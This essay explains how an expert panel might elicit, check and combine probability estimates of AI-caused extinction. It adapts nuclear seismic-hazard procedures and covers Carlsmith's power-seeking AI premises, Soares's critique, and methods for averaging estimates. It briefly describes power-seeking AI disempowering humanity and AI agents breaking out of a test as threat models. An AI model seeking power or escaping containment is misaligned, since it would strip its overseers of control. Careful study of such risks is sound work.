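A nuclear plant has to withstand very rare earthquakes, but no site has records long enough to show how strong those would be. Specialists interpret the same limited data differently, and in the past they couldn't agree on how much shaking a given plant should be built for. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and an industry research institute therefore sponsored the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published guidelines in 1997.

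In the 2018 version of its guidelines, the NRC says a study should capture the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is its upper and lower limits. No quantitative test can prove that a study has captured all three, and the NRC remarks that nobody would need the procedure if such a test existed. Confidence has to come from how the specialists did the work, and from a review panel that follows it from the start.

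The procedure separates people who argue for a view from people who judge it. A proponent presents a model, states its assumptions and defends it against challenges, but has no say in how much weight it gets. Evaluators consider all the relevant models the field has produced and record why they included or rejected each one. An evaluator may temporarily defend her own model if everyone knows she has changed roles and she then returns to being impartial. Some evaluators who did this later recommended against their own models. The team leader must remove an evaluator who keeps taking sides. Reviewers check whether the evaluators have justified their choices, regardless of whether the reviewers agree with those choices.

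Most people famous for a P(doom) figure would count as proponents under these rules. A panel that invited Yampolskiy and LeCun should question both closely but let neither set its range.

Evaluators must also leave out of the range any interpretation that they find indefensible. The NRC tells them not to keep such an interpretation at a token weight just to include everybody's ideas. Token weights can badly distort the result. Suppose the evaluators' defensible interpretations average 0.1%, and out of courtesy they give a weight of 1% to a figure of 99.99% that none of them finds credible. The average rises to 1.1%, and about nine tenths of it comes from that figure.

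The NRC also warns of the opposite mistake. Ranges tend to be too narrow because experts overrate what they know, stay close to numbers they have already seen, and consider only published models. A group should therefore ask whether a good argument could support a figure that none of its members has given.

One of the NRC's precautions would be easy to copy. Evaluators who see early on how much shaking their models predict may adjust the models to get an acceptable answer, so analysts divide the early results by a baseline. The evaluators can then see which assumptions matter without seeing the predicted amount of shaking. An organiser could likewise tell a panel that one assumption raises the risk of extinction fivefold, without saying whether that means from 1% to 5% or from 10% to 50%.

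Evaluators of AI risk mostly can't test their models against past events, as earthquake specialists often can, so when they call an argument "not credible" they may only mean that it is unfamiliar. It is safer for them to set an estimate aside only if it fails a test that they announced beforehand and applied to everyone's estimates.

### Event, reasons and coherence

An estimate needs a stated event and deadline, so the organiser should send back any form that leaves out either, whether the estimate is 99% or zero.

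An estimate also needs reasons that support a figure of roughly that size. Nobody knows how to control a superintelligent AI, which is a reason to worry, but it fits a risk estimate of 10% about as well as one of 95%. Silly mistakes by present chatbots are a reason for calm about those chatbots, but they hardly support an estimate of 0.01% for the rest of the century. Evaluators can ask any member why their odds aren't ten times higher or lower. If the member has no answer, the group can keep the reason as an argument that the risk is higher or lower, and set the figure aside.

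An estimate's consistency with the person's other forecasts is the easiest thing to check. Suppose a sceptic puts extinction by AI before 2101 at one in a million. She also gives a 90% chance that AI surpasses people, a 10% chance that such an AI pursues goals nobody intended, and a 1% chance that people then fail to contain it. Multiplying these gives a 0.09% chance that all three happen. For her extinction estimate to be right, the chance that everyone then dies can be at most about 1 in 900. She may have a good argument that killing everyone is extremely hard, but she has to give it, because her estimate depends on it.

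High estimates can fail in the same way. Someone who gives 99% for extinction by 2050, but only 80% for superhuman AI by then, must believe that extinction is at least 95% likely even if nobody builds superhuman AI:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.99

Most people who give very high figures think that superhuman AI is what makes extinction likely, so one of the two numbers is probably a mistake.

A person's present estimate should also equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. If someone at 95% thinks there is an 80% chance that next year's news will move him to 99%, he must expect his estimate to average 79% in the remaining cases. If he can't imagine news that would reassure him that much, he shouldn't be so confident that he will become more worried. A sceptic who expects every new AI model to confirm her view has the same problem.

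Coherence is only a minimum, because someone can hold a perfectly consistent set of absurd beliefs.

### Allowing for a mistaken argument

Someone who argues for an extreme probability usually shows what it would be if the argument is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to include the chance that it is wrong. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen either way, so

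P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one, times the probability of the other given the first. Writing "given" as a vertical bar,

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

P(X|A) is the argument's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and P(X|not A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

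Now take two claims about AI, with a fallback of 5% for both. One person's argument leads to 99%, and it is 80% likely to be sound:

0.99 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.802

Another person's argument leads to one in a million, and it is 99% likely to be sound:

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

So 99% becomes about 80%, and one in a million becomes about 1 in 2,000. The odds fall by a factor of about 24 for the high estimate and rise by a factor of about 500 for the low one, even though the argument for the low estimate was more reliable.

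This happens because one in a million is a much more extreme claim than 99%, not because the method is biased against sceptics. The equally extreme high estimate is 99.9999%. With the same 99% chance of a sound argument and the same fallback, 99.9999% becomes 99.05%, and its odds fall from a million to 1 to about 104 to 1, a factor of nearly 10,000. A 5% fallback therefore shifts very high figures more than equally extreme low ones. Only a 50% fallback would shift both equally, giving 0.5% and 99.5%.

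Moderate estimates hardly change. If an argument leads to 10% and is 80% likely to be sound, the result is 9%.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues collect evidence on how often careful people make mistakes. According to one statistical model, biomedical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers never get retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

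Their main examples come from particle physics, where people worried that new accelerators might destroy the Earth. An influential safety argument for an accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York, took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below two in a billion per year. Even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the argument, over a million times larger than the risk limit it calculated. The accelerator had already been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument ignored the anthropic shadow. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

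Ord and colleagues suggest judging whether an argument is sound by checking its theory, model and calculations separately. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of its theory, since the physics of his day didn't include radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory but left one reaction out of their model, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons when the bomb yielded 15.

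For a high estimate of AI risk, the theory might be that capable systems with the wrong goals will seek power, and the model might describe how companies would build and use them. For a low estimate, the theory might be that technologies stay under the control of whoever pays for them, and the model might describe how that would work for AI. If a member thinks her theory is 90% likely to be adequate, her model 80% likely to be adequate if the theory is, and her arithmetic 99% likely to be right, then her argument is about 71% likely to be sound. Arguments about AI rest on much less tested theory than arguments about particle collisions, so a 99% chance of being sound seems generous for almost any of them.

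Before applying the formula, the group should ask whether a figure already allows for error. Yampolskiy's 99.99% and LeCun's 0.01% might be what their arguments imply, or what they believe after allowing for errors in them. Correcting a figure twice is a mistake because applying the formula again to the 99% claim, with the same numbers, would lower it from 80% to 65% without anyone having found a new reason for doubt.

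### Where does the fallback come from?

The 5% fallback is an untestable estimate. It matches the median AI researchers gave in 2023, but many of them had presumably heard the arguments on both sides, so their answers don't show what they would believe without one of those arguments. Ord and colleagues admit that the fallback is the hardest part of their formula to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, they write that people "really have very little idea" what it should be.

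The table shows how much the choice matters in the two cases.

| Fallback | 99% claim, argument 80% likely to be sound | One-in-a-million claim, argument 99% likely to be sound |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 79.2% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1% | 79.2% | 0.0011% |
| 5% | 80.2% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 89.2% | 0.5% |

The high claim ends up between 79% and 90% whichever fallback the group chooses. The low claim ends up at roughly a hundredth of the fallback, so it can be anywhere from one in a million to 1 in 200. A group can therefore reject the 99% without agreeing on a fallback, as long as it agrees that the argument has a 20% chance of being wrong and that the fallback is no higher than 50%. With the low claim, people who disagreed about the original figure will mostly just disagree about the fallback instead. (Someone who thinks that doom is 99% likely even if her argument fails can keep her 99% too.)

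As the objection says, the formula can't produce a correct figure from a disputed one, but it does show what each person has to defend. Suppose the sceptic accepts that her argument has a 1% chance of being flawed. To keep her overall estimate within double her original one in a million, she must put the risk at no more than about 1 in 10,000 if the argument is flawed. She therefore needs a second argument that supports a risk that low and would still stand if the first one failed.

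Physicists made arguments of this kind when they assessed the safety of the LHC. They first argued that tiny black holes would evaporate. They then argued that any that didn't would have to lose their electric charge to be dangerous, which the laws of physics probably wouldn't allow. Finally, they argued that a black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, there is only a 1% chance that both are.

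Independent arguments about AI risk are hard to find. A sceptic might argue that AI will stay under human control and that killing every last person is too difficult, but both arguments could fail together if AI becomes far more capable than she expects. Likewise, a pessimist who lists five ways AI could kill everyone may be assuming in all five that AI would have that goal.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example of a low figure. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, co-author of the LHC analysis, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the reasoning behind such a figure had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being flawed, the overall probability could be that low only if the probability given flawed reasoning were below 10⁻³¹.

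Very small probabilities can be defensible. Lottery operators rely on them every week, because people understand how the draw works and have seen it many times. Ord and colleagues apply their method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the safety report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the overall estimate is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

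The group should ask everyone with an extreme figure how likely their argument is to be sound, what probability they would give if it isn't, and why. It can then use the figure corrected for those answers. If someone insists on 99.99% or one in a million but won't answer, the group has the same good reason to set either estimate aside.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Members can also defend an estimate by breaking it into steps. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. It examines one route to catastrophe, in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They also make plans and understand what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith gave each premise in the argument a probability,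 assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
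| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the total to 5%, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for cases that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10%, but he didn't publish new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones had changed. Small increases would have been enough, since raising each of the first five by about a seventh, for example from 65% to 74% and from 40% to 46%, doubles the total.

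Carlsmith found that his own estimate was unstable. When he used low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers to review the report. One reviewer, Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares, wrote in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that 5% was much too low. Soares grouped the later premises together, and Carlsmith had included a three-premise version in an appendix, so their figures are easy to compare.

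| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 35% | 95% |
| Deployed unsafe systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | about 5% | about 77% |

Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's. On a logarithmic scale, a tenth of that gap comes from whether people will be able to build the systems, about a third from how hard it is to make them safe, and more than half from what happens once unsafe ones are in use. Soares expects governments and companies to respond badly, and expects few AI systems to be capable enough to serve as a serious warning but still weak enough for people to stop. Carlsmith expects a good number of warnings. A panel with these two members should spend its time on how people would respond to warnings rather than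 on when powerful AI will arrive.

### How adding premises lowers the total

Carlsmith warns that his method of multiplying the probabilities of premises can make the final estimate too low. People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so each extra premise tends to lower the result. Suppose six premises each deserve 99%, which makes the conclusion 94% likely. A cautious person who never goes above 90% would get 53%, or 28% if the same argument were split into twelve premises.

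When people estimate the chance of a later premise, they may also fail to fully account for the earlier ones being true. If two premises each have a 40% chance and always come true together, the chance of both is 40%, but someone who forgets the connection and multiplies gets 16%. The catastrophe could also happen even if a premise is false, for instance if people built dangerous systems out of curiosity and not because of strong incentives. So if the premise probabilities are right, their product is a minimum for the probability of this kind of catastrophe.

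Soares and another reviewer objected that survival, rather than catastrophe, might be the outcome that requires many things to go right. Framing the argument that way can distort the estimate just as badly. Multiplying twenty premises at 50% each gives catastrophe a probability of about one in a million. If humanity must instead avoid twenty dangers to survive, and has an 80% chance of avoiding each, its chance of survival is about 1%. Someone who chooses how to divide the argument can therefore get almost any answer from probabilities that each sound moderate.

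Splitting an argument into steps can still correct mistakes. One forecaster who discussed the report online said that people tend to overestimate how likely dramatic events are, and that going through the steps one at a time usually brings their estimates down to a more reasonable level. Carlsmith adds that using very few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong.

He checked his estimate by restating the argument with three premises, and again in positive terms, as reasons why humanity would be fine. All the versions gave about a 5% chance of catastrophe. But he had deliberately kept his probabilities consistent and was used to thinking in six premises, so their agreement is weak evidence that the wording didn't matter. A group could test this better by randomly giving some members the six-premise version and others the three-premise one. If the six-premise totals were much lower,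 the group would know that the number of premises was affecting its answers.

Members could also answer the whole question directly and compare that answer with the product of their probabilities for the premises. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, did something close to this when it asked 21 superforecasters about Carlsmith's premises. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports that the forecasters also gave a separate probability for an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI. If the two answers differ widely, a member should work out why before choosing either.

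Another quick check is to restate an estimate as the probability that the event won't happen. A reader commenting on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that 5% means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed like a lot to the reader. That alone isn't a good argument against 5%, since people are rightly more than 95% confident that many specific disasters won't happen. But the check is useful whatever the estimate. For example, someone whose estimate is 95% can ask whether a 5% chance of survival covers all the ways things could turn out better than expected.

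Carlsmith's estimate passes the group's tests. He states the event and the date and gives reasons for each step. He also says he tried to allow for two general reasons for doubt: detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, and most of his friends and colleagues are worried about AI. Soares also states an event and gives reasons for his 77%. So a group that accepts Carlsmith's estimate probably has to accept Soares's too, which leaves it with a wide range.

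### Can two people be right to disagree?

Carlsmith and Soares had read the same report. Philosophers disagree about whether two people with the same evidence can rationally give different probabilities. Supporters of uniqueness think a body of evidence supports exactly one probability for any claim, so at least one of the two men has misjudged the evidence. Supporters of permissivism think evidence sometimes allows more than one.

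Bayes' theorem makes the case for permissivism easiest to see, because it gives a rule for revising a probability but not for choosing the starting one. Suppose two people start from the lowest and highest figures that Freitas Groff got from reference classes, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, and then see evidence that is ten times more likely if AI is going to cause extinction than if it isn't. The evidence multiplies each person's odds by ten, which raises the first person's probability from 0.01% to about 0.1% and the second's from about 17% to 67%. Both have treated the evidence identically, and they would need much more of it to reach similar estimates.

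A supporter of uniqueness would say that at least one of the starting points was unreasonable. If 0.1% and 67% were both rational, someone who believed 0.1% would have to admit that she could just as reasonably have believed 67%, and her view would start to look arbitrary. A permissivist can answer that this person relied on the standards that seem to her most likely to lead to the truth, and that she can accept that someone with other standards is reasonable but mistaken.

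Uniqueness is hard to apply because nobody knows how to find the one correct starting point. Giving every possibility an equal chance doesn't work, because the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. Extinction gets 50% if the only alternative is survival, but a third if survival is split into survival under AI control and survival in freedom.

Permissivism is a problem for the group only in its strongest form, which allows any coherent starting point, so one in a billion and 99.99% could both be rational. The NRC's procedure fits the moderate view that evidence can support several interpretations but not all of them. That seems right for AI as well. A group can work on this basis without settling the philosophical question, because even if only one probability is correct, nobody can currently show which one.

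### What to do when an equal disagrees

Suppose two panel members who have always been equally good at arithmetic multiply the same probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises in their heads, and one gets 5% while the other gets 8%. Most people would say that neither should be confident until they have checked. Conciliationists apply this to disagreement in general, and think that people should move towards the view of a peer, meaning someone equally informed and equally capable. Defenders of the steadfast view think that someone who has in fact reasoned correctly may keep her view. If the second member had got 140%, the first wouldn't need to move, because a probability can't be above 100%.

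Conciliation, or moving toward the view of a peer who disagrees, seems right for mental arithmetic, but it is harder to apply to P(doom) because people disagree about who their peers are. Soares could say that Carlsmith is less reliable because he underrates how hard it is to make AI safe, but that difficulty is what they disagree about. If people may dismiss their opponents on such grounds, they never have to learn from disagreement. They should judge reliability on independent grounds, such as accuracy on other questions. In the 2022 tournament, that accuracy favoured neither side.

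If the evidence supports only one estimate, a disagreement between peers shows that at least one of them has made a mistake, and each has some reason to suspect herself. If permissivism is true, and the same evidence can support different estimates, the peers may disagree only because they started from different reasonable odds. In that case they have less reason to revise their estimates.

The number of people who hold each view is also weak evidence, because specialists are self-selected. If people who happen to arrive at a high estimate go to work on AI safety, specialists will give high estimates on average even if the risk is low.

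The blogger Scott Alexander had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%. In *The Extinction Tournament*, he asked whether the tournament's much lower figures should make him less worried. If he had treated the superforecasters' median of 0.38% as the view of a single peer and moved halfway towards it, he would have ended up at about 17% by averaging the percentages, or about 4% by averaging the log odds. Someone who accepts conciliation therefore still has to choose which scale to average on.

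Conciliation can also hide what members concluded for themselves, so each member should record both the estimate that her own reading of the arguments supports and the one she would act on after considering the others' views. The evaluators should apply their tests to the first estimate, since that is the one her reasons are meant to support.

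## Turning the estimates into a range

After a group sets aside the estimates that failed its tests, it can combine the rest into a single figure, report the range they cover, or both. When the estimates are far apart, one formula for combining them can give a figure several times larger than another.

Suppose an invented panel has nine estimates left for extinction by AI before 2101, which its members have already corrected for possible mistakes in their arguments: 0.0001%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 99%. Their mean is about 21% and their median is 5%. Another kind of average, the geometric mean of odds, is about 2.6%. To calculate it, one converts each probability to odds, multiplies the nine odds together, takes the ninth root and converts the result back to a probability:

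o = (o₁ × o₂ × ... × o₉)^(1/9) ≈ 0.027

p = o / (1 + o) ≈ 2.6%

Taking the geometric mean of the odds is the same as averaging the estimates on a logarithmic scale of odds. A geometric mean of the percentages would be simpler, but it can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. If one person gives a coin a 99% chance of heads and another gives it 1%, the geometric mean of their percentages is 9.9% for heads and 9.9% for tails. The geometric mean of their odds gives 50% for each.

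The table shows how the three averages change when the panel loses an extreme estimate or when one becomes more extreme.

| Estimates used | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 21% | 5% | 2.6% |
| Without 99% | 11% | 3% | 1.0% |
| Without 0.0001% | 23% | 7.5% | 8.8% |
| Without either | 12% | 5% | 3.4% |
| 99.9999% in place of 99% | 21% | 5% | 7.0% |
| One in a billion in place of 0.0001% | 21% | 5% | 1.2% |

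The mean depends heavily on the highest estimate. The member who says 99% contributes 11 of its 21 percentage points, whereas changing the 0.0001% estimate to 0.5% would barely affect it.

The lowest estimate, 0.0001%, pulls the geometric mean of odds down so far that the mean more than triples when the panel drops that estimate. It has more effect than the highest estimate, 99%, only because it is further from the other estimates on the logarithmic scale of odds. The formula is symmetric, so if the most worried member said 99.9999% instead, the two extremes would cancel exactly.

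Making an extreme estimate more extreme does not change the median. But the median depends heavily on who is on the panel, and adding two members who estimate 1% would lower it from 5% to 1%.

### Which average to use

The case for the mean is easiest to see with two surveyors who inspect a holiday flat. One puts the chance that it collapses tonight at 50%, and the other at one in ten trillion. If one of them is right and the guest has no idea which, the chance of collapse is about 25%, the mean of the two estimates, and the guest should leave. The geometric mean of their odds is about one in three million, which would make the flat seem safe enough to sleep in. *Average probabilities, not log odds* discusses a milder case, in which someone who knows nothing about a subject hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and can't tell whom to trust. The mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean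 of odds gives 3.2%.

The mean works badly when one person knows something that the other doesn't. Suppose an outsider gives an event 10% because he knows little about it, and an insider with good information gives it one in 1,000. If the insider says one in 10,000 instead, the mean stays at about 5%, so her information makes almost no difference. But the geometric mean of odds falls from about 1% to 0.3% in the same case.

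Supporters of the geometric mean of odds also point out that it gives the same result whether panel members update on new evidence before or after combining their estimates. Suppose all nine members see evidence that is five times more probable if AI is going to cause extinction than if it isn't (a likelihood ratio of 5). The geometric mean of odds gives about 12% in either order. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities gives 34% if they update first and 57% if they average first.

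Defenders of the mean have a good answer. The evidence was also a small test of the members, because those with high estimates had thought it more probable than the others did. If the panel weights each member in proportion to the probability they gave the evidence, updating before averaging also gives 57%. The inconsistency comes from keeping the weights equal after some members have predicted better than others.

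The geometric mean of odds has a slightly better forecasting record than the mean or the median. It gave better Brier scores when Ville Satopää and colleagues pooled 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 questions about geopolitics. On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, it scored 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean (lower is better). A geometric mean of plain percentages did better still, at 0.114, despite its incoherence. This is probably because Metaculus users tended to overestimate how often things would happen, and that formula lowers estimates a little.

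So the best formula depends on the forecasters' usual errors, and nobody knows what those are when they forecast extinction. The Metaculus forecasts also ran from 1% to 99%, so they don't show how to average 5% with one in a million.

Satopää and colleagues got their best results by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which pushes them further from even. This can help if each forecaster has a different piece of the evidence and is therefore too cautious. Applied to the invented panel, a power of 1.5 would lower the geometric mean of odds from 2.6% to 0.4%. That would be hard to justify for P(doom), because the members have mostly read the same arguments.

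The choice of average can depend on the scoring rule. Suppose two experts say 10% and 50%, and the simplest plan is to repeat one of their figures at random. Under the Brier score, reporting the mean, 30%, gives the largest guaranteed improvement over that plan, lowering the expected penalty by 0.04 whether or not the event happens. Under the logarithmic score, reporting the geometric mean of odds, 25%, does so, with a gain of about 0.11 either way. A group therefore has a reason to use the geometric mean of odds if it cares about the difference between 1% and 0.01%, and the mean if it rounds both to zero.

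For AI risk, the mean seems closer to right as a betting probability, because people at opposite ends seem to have incompatible pictures of what AI will do. They are more like the two surveyors than like people with different pieces of one picture. But the mean gives each picture a weight of one ninth only because nine people were left on the panel. A group that must publish one figure could give the median as a description of its members' opinions, with the other two averages beside it.

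### Trimming and the answers of zero

Some forecasting groups drop the highest and lowest estimates before averaging, as Samotsvety did with seven forecasts of nuclear risk. Trimming protects the average from typos, misread questions and people who exaggerate to influence the result. On the invented panel, trimming lowers the mean from 21% to 12% and raises the geometric mean of odds from 2.6% to 3.4%.

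Dropping one estimate from each end can affect the result unevenly, depending on which average the group uses. With the mean, nearly all the change comes from dropping the 99%. If the estimates have already passed the group's tests, this method also removes them for being unusual rather than for faulty reasoning. If the group suspects a typing error, it can ask the person who gave the estimate.

Quantile ranges are a better use of the same idea. They keep every estimate in the record and show where the middle ones fall. The middle half of the invented panel's estimates run from 0.5% to 20%, and the middle seven run from 0.1% to 50%. The group can then list the two estimates outside the wider range separately, with the reasons given for them.

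The 2022 tournament shows that the choice of forecasters can matter far more than the choice of average. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted participants' forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 into yearly risks. The mean was 0.12% a year, the median 0.013% and the geometric mean 0.0055%, so the highest average was about 22 times the lowest. But the forecast at the 95th percentile was 489,000 times the forecast at the 5th. Over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, the total risk is about 37% at the 95th percentile and one in a million at the 5th.

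Grilo had to leave out seven forecasts of exactly zero, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. He considers such forecasts unreasonable, since nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive. But nobody had answered 100%, so leaving out the zeros removed only low forecasts and raised the averages. The median can include zeros, because it counts them as the lowest answers. A group that uses odds should ask anyone who answers 0% or 100% for the most extreme odds they would defend.

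### Why the spread is not a confidence interval

The range "0.1% to 50%" does not mean that the true risk probably lies between those figures. A confidence interval does support a claim of roughly that kind. If a pollster computes 95% intervals from random samples of voters, about 95% of them will, over many polls, contain the true share of the vote. But the panel isn't a random sample, and an extinction forecast has no equivalent of the true vote share for an interval to contain.

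Adding members doesn't help either. The standard error of the invented panel's mean, which measures how much the mean would vary between random samples, is about 11 percentage points. With 900 members and the same spread of opinions, the standard error would fall to about one point, and a careless writer could report a risk of 21%, give or take two percentage points. The 900 people might know nothing that the original nine didn't. Agreement can mislead in the same way. If all nine members had read one persuasive book and answered 5%, their range would have no width, though the book could be wrong.

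The width of the range shows how much the panel's members disagree, which is only a rough guide to how wrong they could be. The range from 0.1% to 50% contains seven of the panel's nine estimates (78%), but that doesn't give it a 78% chance of being right.

### Bates's 1.6%

The health economist Bates treated people's disagreement as a distribution of possible risks. He wrote *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* for a 2022 essay contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation. He surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people often discuss AI risk, asking for the probabilities of six steps to catastrophe, adapted from Carlsmith's premises. The questions were conditional on somebody building artificial general intelligence and had no deadline. He averaged the answers for each step and multiplied the six averages to get 18.7%.

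He then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to explain why nobody has seen aliens. A spreadsheet picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the six answers together. After 5,000 rounds, about half of the products were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more. Their geometric mean of odds was about 1.6%.

Low answers have a large effect in this procedure because high ones can't make up for them. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth answer of 100% doesn't raise the product. Bates thinks people overlook this when they estimate AI risk, and so settle on a middling figure when a low one is more likely.

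The method suits the question of whether alien civilisations exist. Scott Alexander explained it by imagining that God flips a coin and creates ten billion civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that there are none. Commenters on Bates's essay objected that uncertainty about a probability works differently. If a coin flip decides whether the risk of extinction is 3% or 33%, the risk before the flip is 18%.

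The same objection applies to his results. About 7.6% of his products were above 35%. If the products describe worlds we might be living in, those dangerous worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall risk, which is more than 1.6%. Someone who accepts his model should bet using the mean of all the products, 9.65%.

The random mixing causes a separate problem because it assumes that answers to different steps are unrelated. Suppose one person gives 10% to both of two steps and another gives 90% to both. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 1% and 81%, with a mean of 41%. Mixing their answers adds two products of 9%, which lowers the mean to 25%. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters."

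In his survey, though, the mixing seems to have mattered less than the averaging. At a reader's request, he multiplied each respondent's own six answers and took the geometric mean of odds of those products, which gave 2.3%, not far from 1.6%. A few very low answers mattered much more. When another reader suggested checking the outliers, he dropped the lowest tenth of the answers, and the figure rose to about 7%.

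Splitting the argument into six steps also lowers the overall probability, as Carlsmith warned. Six numbers picked at random between 10% and 90% have an average product of 0.5⁶, which is also 1.6%.

Bates's main reply is that the distribution matters more than any average. He compares AI risk to a house with a 10% overall chance of catching fire each year. The chance is 50% if a bad electrician wired it and 1% otherwise. An owner who knows only the average might buy expensive insurance, when the sensible thing is to find out who did the wiring. The reasoning works for houses, but the survey can't show that AI risk has the same structure. A respondent might answer 50% because she thinks the outcome is a pure coin toss, or because she thinks humanity is either almost certainly safe or almost certainly doomed and can't tell which. The survey recorded the same number in both cases, although only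 the second resembles Bates's example.

### Beliefs without a single number

Instead of choosing a single probability, a group can use a set of them, called an imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* suggests thinking of the set as a committee whose members each have precise opinions and together represent one person's beliefs. The invented panel's set might contain every probability from 0.1% to 50%.

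Philosophers who favour imprecise probabilities think that vague evidence calls for vague beliefs. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives a good example of this view before arguing against it. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It would be odd to insist that the next object has a 54% chance of being toothpaste, and a better computer wouldn't help. By contrast, 50% is clearly the right probability that an even number of humans was born in 1984, even though most people have no evidence either way.

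When a member doesn't know how large a risk is, admitting it is better than giving a precise distribution. Suppose she tries to express her ignorance by giving an equal chance to every power of ten from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ up to 1. Her median is 10⁻⁵⁰, but her mean is about 1 in 230, and nearly all of that comes from the 1% chance that the risk is above one in ten. The mean depends on where she starts the range, and she has no reason to prefer one starting point to another. If she had started at 10⁻¹⁰ instead, her mean would have been ten times higher, about 4%.

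A set can also record agreements that a range hides. Suppose every panel member thinks a certain treaty would halve the odds of extinction, and their estimates range from 0.1% to 50% without the treaty and from 0.05% to 33% with it. The set shows that every member thinks the treaty would help, but the two ranges overlap too much to show this.

Critics can object that a range replaces one overly exact number with two. Lyon (2017) treats sets of probabilities as models of vagueness, which makes the exact endpoints less of a problem. On that view, "0.1% to 50%" is a convenient way to describe a belief that has no exact limits.

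### How a range learns

A panel updates a set of probabilities by applying Bayes' theorem to each one. Suppose the panel sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5. At the low end, odds of 1 to 999 become 5 to 999, or about 0.5%, and at the high end, even odds become 5 to 1, or about 83%.

The range has moved up but not narrowed. The odds at the top are still 999 times the odds at the bottom, and in percentage points the range has grown from about 50 to about 83. Very strong evidence would make the members agree for practical purposes. For example, a likelihood ratio of a million would take the two ends to 99.9% and 99.9999%, but nobody expects evidence that strong about extinction before it is too late to matter.

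The range can narrow on the logarithmic scale if members interpret the same evidence differently. If the member at 0.1% had been sure that AI agents couldn't break out of a test, a breakout might have a likelihood ratio of 20 for her. For the member at 50%, who expected a breakout, the likelihood ratio might be only 2. Their estimates would become about 2% and 67%, and the ratio between their odds would fall from 999 to 100. This is a reason to ask members in advance how much particular events would change their estimates.

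If a group tries to be completely open-minded by starting with every probability between 0 and 1, evidence can never change its range. After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, for example, odds of 1 to 10 become 1 to 2, but odds of 1 to 50 become 1 to 10. For any odds t, the original range includes t/5, which the evidence raises to t, so the updated range is the same as the old one. Including 0 and 1 doesn't help, because no evidence can change either.

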